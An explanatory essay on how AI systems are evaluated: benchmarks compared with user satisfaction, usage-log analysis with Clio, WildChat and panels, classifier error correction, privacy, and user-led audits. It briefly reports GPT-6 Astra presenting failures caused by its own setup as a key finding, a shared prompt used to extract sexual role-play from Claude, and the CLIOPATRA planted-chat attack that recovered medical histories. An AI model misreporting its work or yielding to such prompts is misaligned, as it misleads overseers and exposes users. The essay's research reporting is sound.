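Companies rarely publish the requirements they dropped, so it is hard to say how often needs get lost in this way. Research papers give an indirect view. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 per cent explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects. The papers predate today's chatbots, and a method can meet a need that its inventors never mention. Still, if a field's most admired papers leave out who needs the work, students who learn from them will probably leave it out too.

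Bhatt and colleagues found in interviews that explanations of model decisions mostly went to engineers. These interviews are also several years old, but they remain useful because the interviewees gave reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had picked up correlations with no causal basis. Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a user waited, and some risked revealing personal data from the training set. Many organisations had never settled what an explanation should achieve. One research scientist said that senior managers had pushed hard for explainability, which at times became a box-ticking exercise.

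Some of these reasons are decent. For example, a loan officer may be worse off with a misleading explanation than with none. But there was also outside demand for explanations, and one company wanted them so that it could answer customers' complaints. The extent of that demand is unclear because the main set of interviews covered roughly thirty executives, scientists, engineers and professors, whose accounts of what end users wanted were second-hand.

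### What people disliked about voice assistants

For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk to one of seven voice models for ten minutes. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal, such as planning a week's meals or booking a flight in a simulated system. Participants then rated their model from 1 to 6 and explained their ratings. The researchers compared the ratings with the models' scores on 40 benchmark tasks, weighting the tasks equally.

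| Model | Benchmark score (0 to 1) | Average satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.575 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.575 | 4.21 |
| Voxtral Small | 0.507 | 3.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 0.498 | 4.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 0.466 | 3.69 |
| Ultravox | 0.384 | 3.34 |

The benchmark identified the worst model and roughly sorted the rest, but it gave identical scores to GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni, which users rated more than three-quarters of a point apart. The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, so the benchmark accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in average satisfaction. With only seven models, the correlation is very uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.98.

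The written comments suggest what the benchmark missed. Of the 741 people who left feedback, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction. Gan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort these responses into 25 categories, allowing more than one category per response. Users complained of an unnatural or robotic way of speaking in 42.8 per cent of them, failure to carry out the task in 23.7 per cent, and slowness in 23.0 per cent. Only 8.7 per cent complained that the assistant had misheard them, although voice benchmarks commonly test speech recognition.

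Users seem to care more about getting things done than about a pleasant voice, judging by their ratings. Overall satisfaction correlated most strongly with how effectively the assistant handled the task (0.78) and with the quality of its answers (0.77), and least with how natural it sounded (0.63). Satisfied users may still complain, for example about a flat voice. GPT-4o-audio had the highest share of complaints about slowness but also the highest satisfaction.

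The set-up may have influenced both results. Instructions on the rating page were to be critical and to keep most ratings between 2 and 5, which invites small complaints. Participants also earned an extra dollar for completing an assigned task, so they had a reason to care about success that a person at home would not have. The paper's claim that conversational quality accounts for 78.9 per cent of dissatisfaction is too strong, because that figure counts some responses two or three times. Of the dissatisfied people, 56.7 per cent mentioned a robotic voice, stilted conversation or long-winded answers.

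Gan and colleagues also weighted the benchmark questions to match users' ratings. Predicted and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.98 with 100 well-chosen questions and at 0.95 with all 15,964. Both figures are inflated because they include six models whose ratings helped set the weights. Even so, the experiment suggests that the benchmark already measured much of what users cared about, but that weighting the questions equally had obscured it.

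### Benchmarks and the work people want done

Reweighting cannot help when the benchmark omits what a user wants. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) compares interviews with scientists and engineers against the benchmarks planned for a research assistant. One engineer usually wanted a hint, while the benchmarks scored complete solutions. Researchers wanted a system that would challenge their flawed reasoning, but the tests only measured whether it could find errors in papers. The engineer had also spent a year implementing an algorithm whose details were scattered through the appendices of several papers, whereas the corresponding test was to replicate a single paper.

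An organisation can avoid much of this mismatch by testing models on its own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

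In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same average score, 65 per cent. At the time, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed GPT-6 Astra higher on the index. The round had 11 tasks, so one or two could noticeably change an average, but GPT-6 Astra's higher place on the index did not translate into better work for Epoch.

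A score of 65 means the work met 65 per cent of the points on a grading sheet, and those may have been the easy ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about those models. An employee who made that mistake would have to redo the work, even if the rest of the report was tidy. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement, and clearly defined tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark.

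The standard was Epoch's own, and another employer might have accepted the cluttered chart that Epoch's designer improved. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar idea to freelance projects, from architecture to animation. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index first appeared, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for a later model, Fable 5. The figures are low because client acceptance is a stricter test, and their rapid rise shows that progress on conventional benchmarks eventually leads to more work that paying clients would accept.

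For everyday chat, differences between leading models may matter less to users than the rankings imply. The survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically distinguishable difference in satisfaction between the top three consumer platforms, even though their leaderboard positions kept changing. It suggests that once models are good enough, the interface, price and style of answer may matter more. Satisfaction may also be similar because people who dislike a chatbot tend to leave it, so those who stay are fairly satisfied on any platform.

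### When users want different things

Asking users does not settle what to test if they disagree. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) showed 837 people in the United States the results of two imaginary job-matching systems, asked which was better, and repeated this twenty times. Yokota and Nakao used the choices to estimate how much weight each person put on seven measures of accuracy and fairness, then grouped people with similar preferences.

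The two largest groups, with 377 and 368 people, favoured different measures. One favoured specificity, the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the system correctly predicts to be unsuccessful, and the other favoured precision, the share of recommended applicants whom employers hire. Suppose employers hired 20 of 100 applicants. A system that recommends five people, four of whom were hired, has a precision of 80 per cent and a specificity of 79/80, or about 99 per cent. A second system that recommends 20 people, 17 of whom were hired, has a precision of 85 per cent and a specificity of 77/80, or about 96 per cent. The group that favoured specificity would choose the first system, and the group that favoured precision would choose the second, which recommends 15 more applicants.

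If a developer averaged everyone's preferences, these two groups would largely cancel out. The average would also hide the views of three small groups, 92 people in all, who were the only ones with definite views on the fairness measures and who disagreed about which measure mattered. The two large groups barely differed in age, income, race or politics, so a developer who recruited a demographically balanced panel could still miss the main disagreement.

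The result could also have appeared if many participants chose more or less at random. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, and random choices could produce two mirror-image groups of nearly equal size, with much the same kinds of people in each. Yokota and Nakao removed 189 people who failed attention checks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The sample also has gaps. Although the study was about job-matching, every participant was employed. About five of the 837 were 65 or older, and 94.8 per cent had experience of building a machine-learning model. Gan and colleagues accepted only native English speakers from the United States, and they limit their conclusion that speech recognition is largely solved to native speakers in controlled conditions. Their results do not show how a voice model would serve a farmer in Malawi who asks about maize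 in Chichewa, or the pharmacy customer with the stammer. Both studies were designed to involve users in evaluation, but both recruited through online platforms for paid tasks, which reach some users far more easily than others.

### How much say users get

Schwartz and colleagues describe a process from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for deciding how much developers should involve people. Developers first identify the groups a system is most likely to harm. They then inform, consult, partner with or empower people, depending on how much is at stake.

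Informing customers at the pharmacy would mean telling them that the assistant is coming. Consulting them would mean asking for their views and then deciding without them. As partners, customers who stammer might help choose the measure and supply the recordings. Empowerment would let them decide something themselves, such as whether to hold back a new version until it interrupted them less often. Consultation would probably have produced comments about the assistant's voice and left word error rate as the measure, because few customers know it exists.

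Most projects stay at the lower levels of participation. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people, often about limited aspects of a design, and seldom let them share decisions about what the system was for or whether to build it. A project can call itself participatory after a single workshop, and judging whether that workshop mattered requires knowing which decisions were still open at the time.

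Involving users more deeply has drawbacks too. It takes participants' time as well as the company's, and people with two jobs or a sick child have less to spare. A panel of five people who stammer may disagree among themselves, or their views may differ from those of people who did not take part. If the panel can block a release, it can also delay an improvement that other customers are waiting for. These are reasons to choose carefully which decisions to share, but not to exclude users from deciding how to measure the system's performance, where an hour of their time could save the company an expensive mistake.

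### What developers can say in reply

Users cannot always state their needs, and sometimes they do not have them yet. The 2026 paper *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* proposes a "premature execution" score to measure what happens when a model acts before the user knows what they want. The score is the sum over the conversation of *eₜ*(1 − *cₜ*)*Bₜ*, where *eₜ* is how firmly the model commits to one way of doing the task at turn *t*, *cₜ* is how clear the user is about the aim at that turn, and *Bₜ* is the burden of revision that follows. Both *eₜ* and *cₜ* run from 0 to 1.

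Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a eulogy for his father and has only a vague idea of the tone (*c* = 0.2). The chatbot writes the whole speech at once (*e* = 1), and five rounds of revision follow. If each round counts as one unit of burden, the score for that turn is 1 × 0.8 × 5, or 4. If the chatbot first asks what his father was like (*e* = 0.1) and only one revision follows, the score is 0.08. *c* is hard to estimate because the man himself may not know how unclear he is. A developer who had asked him beforehand what he needed would have learned little, because he would have said only "a eulogy".

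Some users want things that harm them. Only 2.3 per cent of the dissatisfied participants in Gan and colleagues' study complained that the assistant was too agreeable or failed to push back, and 4.7 per cent mentioned incorrect or unreliable information. These faults may have been rare, but users may also not have noticed or minded them, because flattery is pleasant and a wrong answer often looks like a right one. A developer who fixed problems in order of complaints would work on the robotic voice first and might never get to the flattery. Other users want to harm someone else, for example by making sexual images of people without their consent, and a developer should refuse them however much of the market they make up.

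General-purpose systems raise a different problem, because they have no single group of users to consult. The pharmacy can find its customers, but the company that built the underlying model serves students, programmers, grieving sons and thousands of businesses, and it cannot convene a panel for each. It can reasonably leave part of the work to deployers, who know their own setting. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluations in real settings use measures suited to the particular task, which in health care might include what happened to the patient as well as whether the diagnosis was right. This arrangement works only if the deployer tests the system, and a small pharmacy may assume that the model's developer has already done so.

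Developers are also right that general benchmarks are informative. As Jabbour and colleagues note, these benchmarks let different people repeat the same test and compare models on equal terms, which Epoch's hand-graded tasks do not easily allow. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, although the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. A company choosing among fifty models would do better to use such scores than to rely only on interviewing users about all fifty.

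An average can also hide a group whose results the developer already has. The pharmacy's last test included recordings of people who stammer, and its data included the assistant's interruptions. To find the rise from 20 to 40 per cent, the manager only needed to ask for the two groups' results separately. Because people who stammer made up only 1 per cent of the recordings, the estimate might be rough, and the pharmacy might have to collect more recordings before trusting it, but that is a much smaller task than finding out what every user wants.

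## What can records of real conversations show?

A usage log contains whatever people typed, including requests nobody at the company had thought of, whereas a panel of users can comment only on what its organisers present to it. But the log is too long for anyone to read. At a minute per message, one person would need almost 5,000 years to read a single day of ChatGPT's consumer traffic from June 2025.

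Most published studies follow similar steps. Researchers obtain conversations, with more or less explicit consent, and remove names and other identifying details. They draw a sample, have a language model label each conversation in it, and check some of the labels by hand. The published results are totals such as "10 per cent about health". A mistake or an arbitrary choice at any step can change those totals.

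### How Clio works

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published an unusually full account of one such system. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turns raw conversations into a map of what people use Claude for.

Suppose a father writes that his six-year-old daughter Ellie, who goes to a village school in Devon, has a fever, and asks how much paracetamol to give her. Clio first has a small version of Claude answer set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants, with an instruction to leave out anything private. The answer might be "asks for a dose of fever medicine for a child". If the model follows the instruction, its answers won't include Ellie's name, her school or Devon.

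Clio then converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It groups the answers with a standard method called k-means, which starts with *k* centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The father's question would probably end up in a group with other questions about children's medicines.

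Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details, and a further check removes any group whose description still contains any. Clio then arranges the groups in layers, so an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to people who want help with a dark comedy. The analyst sees titles, descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

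Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the broad categories with 94 per cent accuracy. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. The main weakness was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests.

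Clio has revealed conditions that its developers had not planned for. Anthropic runs separate programs that flag harmful conversations. Comparing their results with Clio's groups of conversations showed that they often wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A tester would have had little reason to include such statistics in a safety test. The programs also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

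### Badly worded questions

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside research groups use it in spring 2026. Each group wrote its own questions, Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the totals. They could publish results that embarrassed the company, though Anthropic removed or altered a few categories, such as ones that described how users got around its safeguards.

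A badly worded question is hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a study in which Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running. Claude will supply one even for someone who only wanted book recommendations. Similarly, if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something. Descriptions also tend to be too negative, so that ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

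The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations they could read. This helped only partly, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

The Stanford group's checks show how limited such testing can be. For each question, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels agreed 56 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team had adjusted the instructions to fit those same conversations. Even ten out of ten on new conversations would be weak evidence, since a model that errs a quarter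 of the time would get all ten right in about 6 per cent of attempts (0.75¹⁰).

Shao and colleagues rated the stakes of the tasks people bring to Claude and classed 56 per cent as "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning, for example, that the task affected outsiders or was hard to undo. Anthropic summarises this as over half of Claude conversations, which seems too high. The published shares add up to 100 per cent without counting the 34 per cent of conversations that contained no task to rate, so the proportion of all conversations with such tasks is probably nearer 37 per cent (0.66 × 56).

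About 24 per cent of the rated conversations about legal and financial guidance were high-stakes. A log can help a developer estimate both how often each kind of request occurs and how much harm a failure would do, *hᵢ*, although the harm figure is only a rough estimate from a model.

### Who is in the records

AI companies hold the largest logs. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues, covered only consumer plans, not business or education accounts. It excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages and people who gave their age as under 18. Children using a parent's account could still be included. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the researchers worked in a closed environment that released results only for groups of 100 or more users.

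Outsiders who want to read conversations need people to donate them. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, created WildChat by offering free use of ChatGPT's models on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. Users had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats. They needed no account, which may have attracted people in countries where ChatGPT is unavailable, people who could not afford a subscription, and people who did not want certain requests linked to their names.

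*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a link. People tend to share a chat because it is useful, funny or alarming, and they are less likely to share one about their debts. Some may also have meant the link only for a friend. The collection is also uneven across chatbots. In a filtered version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes, 94,086 of 129,584 conversations come from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude.

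Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about one conversation per person per week. Unlike WildChat's creators, the Rutgers researchers know something about the users, so they can compare mothers with fathers or students with everyone else. However, people who agree to share a year of chats may use ChatGPT quite differently from people who would refuse.

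| Record | Conversations | How they get in | Who or what is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 study | over 1 million | the company samples its own log | workplace accounts, people who opted out of training |
| Stanford's part of the Claude pilot | 249,834 | the company samples its own log | workplace accounts, users of Claude's coding agent |
| WildChat, first release | over 1 million | users consent in exchange for free access | people content with an ordinary account |
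| ShareChat | 142,808 | users publish a link | matters that people keep private |
| State of the Prompt | 3.4 million | panel members agree to share a year of use | people outside the US, people unwilling to share |

These differences make it hard to interpret a contrast between two records. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* uses both ShareChat and a later, larger release of WildChat, and warns that the two differ in how they gathered conversations, where users live, which model versions answered and what the stored text preserves. If people question the chatbot's answers more often in one record than in the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

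### Health and life advice

Health was the largest of 28 subjects in the Rutgers panel, at 10.2 per cent of conversations, counting only those mainly about health or medicine. The share was 22 per cent when a second classifier was applied to every conversation to detect any health content, including emotional support. OpenAI's figure, in Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, is just over 5 per cent of messages worldwide.

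All three figures could be right. A conversation about a boiler repair may take thirty messages and one about ibuprofen only two, so health can make up a larger share of conversations than of messages. Americans may also ask about health more than other people do. Emotional support makes up a fifth of the broader Rutgers count, which would still be nearly 18 per cent without it. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from conversations that touch on health but are mainly about something else, such as writing an email to ask for sick leave. A developer using these figures to decide how much of a test should deal with health could justify anything from a twentieth to a fifth.

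The details may be more useful to a tester than the total. Health's share of conversations peaks at about one in eight, at around 5 and 6 a.m., and mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers do. A realistic test would therefore include a tired parent describing a child's symptoms. Of the panel's political conversations, 53 per cent were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, which a developer may overlook if they think of political testing as checking for bias in arguments about elections.

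In November 2026, the *New York Times* reported that, according to an internal OpenAI document, users seek life advice in about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships (see also Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru*, 2026). *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that an employee gave the document to the newspaper and that OpenAI had not published the numbers. The *Times* article follows a hedge-fund worker in Manhattan who has ChatGPT interpret messages from the women he dates and uploads transcripts of the dates to Claude for analysis.

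The internal document's figures imply that about 7 per cent of conversations (nearly half of 15 per cent) sought relationship advice. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that OpenAI's 2025 study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent. Requests for relationship advice may well have grown, but the two figures don't establish that they almost quadrupled in a year or so, because the earlier study classified messages rather than conversations. It also had a broad category called "practical guidance", with 28.3 per cent of chats, which could have absorbed some questions that the internal document counts as life advice. Without both sets of instructions to the classifier, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference comes from changes in what users ask and how much from changes in labelling.

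### Two per cent of the storytellers

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found fiction, including fan fiction, role-play and erotica, in 34 per cent of the 573,453 English-language conversations in WildChat's first release. One user repeatedly asked, with different details each time, for a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage.

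About 2 per cent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80 per cent of these conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that there were about 10,000 users. If that estimate refers to the people who asked for fiction, as seems likely, around 200 people averaged nearly 800 conversations each. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 to 7.1 per cent.

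The two percentages weight users differently. If user *u* has *nᵤ* conversations and a fraction *fᵤ* of them are fiction, the share of all conversations that are fiction is Σ *nᵤfᵤ* / Σ *nᵤ*, which gives a user with 800 conversations 800 times the weight of a user with one. Taking one random conversation from each of *U* users gives, on average, (1/*U*) Σ *fᵤ*, which weights every user equally. A developer needs the first percentage to predict the total number of failures, but something closer to the second to estimate how many people would run into a fault in story-writing. A developer who reports only the first may mistake the habits of 200 people for widespread behavior.

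*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) classified prompts from the larger WildChat release, leaving out those of fewer than 20 words, and found that 10.8 per cent were for story generation. That is well above OpenAI's figure of 1.4 per cent for fiction-writing, which *What do people actually use ChatGPT for* quotes from Chatterji and colleagues' study.

Heavy users do not explain the whole difference. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares the larger WildChat release with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users (a distance of 0.19, where 0 means identical) than to that of its least active users (0.28). Yet creative writing and editing made up 21.6 per cent of conversations among WildChat's least active users and only 3.5 per cent among Copilot's. The share was lower among WildChat's most active users, at 14.9 per cent, which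 is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' result. The two papers use different releases and categories, and a few hundred extraordinary storytellers may have less effect in a set of 4.8 million conversations. In any case, limiting each person to one conversation would not make WildChat's users representative of the public.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that the companies' numbers err in the other direction, by understating sexual use. Recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although 10 per cent of the WildChat conversations they examined were sexually explicit. The companies may have put such chats into a bland category like "content creation". The suspicion is fair, but Anthropic has reported some sexual use. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that used one complicated prompt to get sexual role-play out of Claude, which Clio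 detected because the conversations were so alike.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Researchers who check a classifier by hand can use its precision and recall to adjust their totals. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category, and recall is the share of conversations in the category that the classifier flags. The number of correct flags equals the number flagged times precision, and also equals the true number of conversations in the category times recall. The true number is therefore the number flagged × precision / recall.

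For fiction, Gupta and colleagues measured the classifier's precision at 97 per cent and its recall at 94 per cent on 300 conversations. Correcting for these errors raises fiction's share from 34 to 35 per cent. The classifier did worse on explicit material, with 84 per cent precision and 69 per cent recall, and the correction raises that share from about 10 to about 12 per cent. The second correction is rough, because a random sample of 300 would contain only a few dozen explicit conversations.

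Classifier errors distort the counts of rare categories more. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a medical emergency, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations it will flag 950 real emergencies and 9,990 others, so an analyst who trusts the total will overestimate emergencies elevenfold. A check of a few hundred random conversations would probably not include any real emergencies. Conditions that developers did not anticipate are often rare, so a log's percentages are least reliable for the cases developers most need to learn about. The flagged conversations can still be a good place to look for real cases, if someone is allowed to read them.

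### Emotional use

In 2024, testers with early access to a new, more humanlike voice for ChatGPT thanked it more often and, when the testing ended, told it "I'll miss you". MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the voice feature inspired OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being. OpenAI and MIT researchers published the results in 2025.

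One part of the study used classifiers to search logs of more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence on the chatbot.

The log could show that such people existed and how unusual they were, which no test before release could have done, but not whether heavy use had made them dependent. A man who talks to ChatGPT for three hours a night may be lonely because of it, or he may have started because he was already lonely after his divorce.

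The other part was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Participants were randomly assigned to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice. This made nine groups of roughly 109 people. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the voice or the topic. People who used a voice seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users.

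The trial was randomised, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. Its most quoted finding, that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less with other people, is therefore only a correlation, like the findings from the log. Every group also used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it. A month with paid recruits also cannot reveal much about a person who has confided in a chatbot for two years. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by asking some willing heavy users to cut down.

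### What the log leaves out

The father's question about paracetamol might be one line long. Whether an answer is safe depends on how much Ellie weighs and what she has already taken, and the log contains these facts only if he typed them. The log also does not show whether he gave her the dose, rang a doctor or checked the packet. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has access only to conversations, not to what users really intend or do next. The Rutgers classifier used only the person's side of each conversation, so its counts can show that many people ask about health but not how good the answers were.

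Some apparent measurements of what happened after a response are guesses. Shao and colleagues found that users took Claude's output without changes in 21 per cent of the least critical tasks and 13 per cent of the most critical. They note that the true figures are probably lower, because people may edit the text after leaving the chat. A user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up, and many failures leave no sign in the text.

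Researchers can fill part of the gap by following up on conversations. With permission, they could send members of a panel like the one at Rutgers a short questionnaire the day after a conversation about a symptom. A hospital that runs its own chatbot could compare conversations with what later happened to the patients. Both methods would make the privacy problem worse, because they would reveal far more about each person than a count of topics does.

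### Privacy and the rare user

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and some do not expect anyone else to read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Donated conversations can contain such information too. WildChat's creators automatically removed names and email addresses, but later researchers still found sensitive details, and Gupta and colleagues wonder how many users read the consent notice.

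Systems like Clio partly address this objection, since a model reads the conversations and analysts see only groups of them. However, when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it does not apply the minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the data it planned to publish. They could not identify any user, though they did link one group to a popular piece of open-source software. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), however, describes a successful attack on a local copy of Clio. The researchers ran the copy on invented medical chats mixed with WildChat conversations, and added chats written to make the system reveal a particular person's details. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they could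 recover the person's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, and they were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found it.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system because an attacker would not know when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask, and the planted chats would have to be drawn from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know the study's design. Anthropic's analysis covers a stranger who plants conversations and a researcher with bad intentions, but not one person who is both. The Imperial College team worked from finished results, so its audit did not test this case. The attack is probably difficult in practice, but the argument for that depends more on the size of Claude's traffic than on Clio's filters.

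A stronger safeguard, differential privacy, limits what anyone can learn about one person, no matter what they already know. An analysis *M* satisfies it if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*, Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]. With ε = 1, adding the father's conversation can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without it. In practice, the system adds random noise to its counts, so 400 conversations about children's medicines might appear as 407.

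*SHIP* (2026) and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) apply this guarantee to the analysis of chatbot conversations. The second also tests a simpler method, in which the model that writes a group's description is given only a noisy count and a few words from a public list. For the father's group, these might be "child", "fever" and "dose". This protects Ellie well, but if the list has no word for a new use of a chatbot, the description cannot mention it, and an analyst studying unanticipated conditions is looking for new uses.

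Minimum group sizes have a similar drawback. Annamalai and colleagues give the example of a 50-conversation minimum. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that minimum means any use rarer than one in 5,000 will usually disappear or merge into a broader group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the audit, which will hide more uses. If the deckhand with four months of income had asked a chatbot for help with the loan application, the conversation would probably have been grouped under "personal finance", with nothing to show what was unusual about it.

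## What do users notice and report, and what do they miss?

Users know much of what a log leaves out. The father who asked about paracetamol knows how much Ellie weighs and whether her fever came down. Users also recognise faults that a developer's staff may miss. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) mentions a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release, when users complained, that the software also labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

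Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday auditing" for cases in which ordinary users find and investigate a system's harmful behaviour during normal use. They collected 15 cases and described four stages. Somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose and test explanations, and the company or the users try to fix it. Some audits never reach the last stage.

### How Twitter's users tested the photo crop

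In September 2020, a researcher called Madland posted a screenshot on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He may have noticed this partly because he was already thinking about software that fails to recognise dark-skinned faces. He flipped the picture to swap the two men's positions, and the preview still showed him.

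He posted about this too, and other users began testing the crop with their own pictures. One put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. The tester then swapped McConnell's red tie with Obama's blue one in case the color mattered, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined in to explain that the crop did not use facial recognition.

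The algorithm was trained on records of people's eye movements to predict where someone would look first. It scored every part of a picture and centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. A face that scored only slightly higher than another could therefore be the only one shown in the preview.

Newspapers picked up the story, and Twitter responded within weeks. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company admitted that it should have anticipated the potential for harm and promised people more control over how their pictures appear. Twitter had tested the algorithm before release and found no racial or gender bias. It ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, each time combining one face from each group in a single image and recording which face the algorithm selected.

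Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that a larger test did find a 4 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and 8 per cent in favour of women over men. By then Twitter had started to show photos of standard shapes in full on phones, because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

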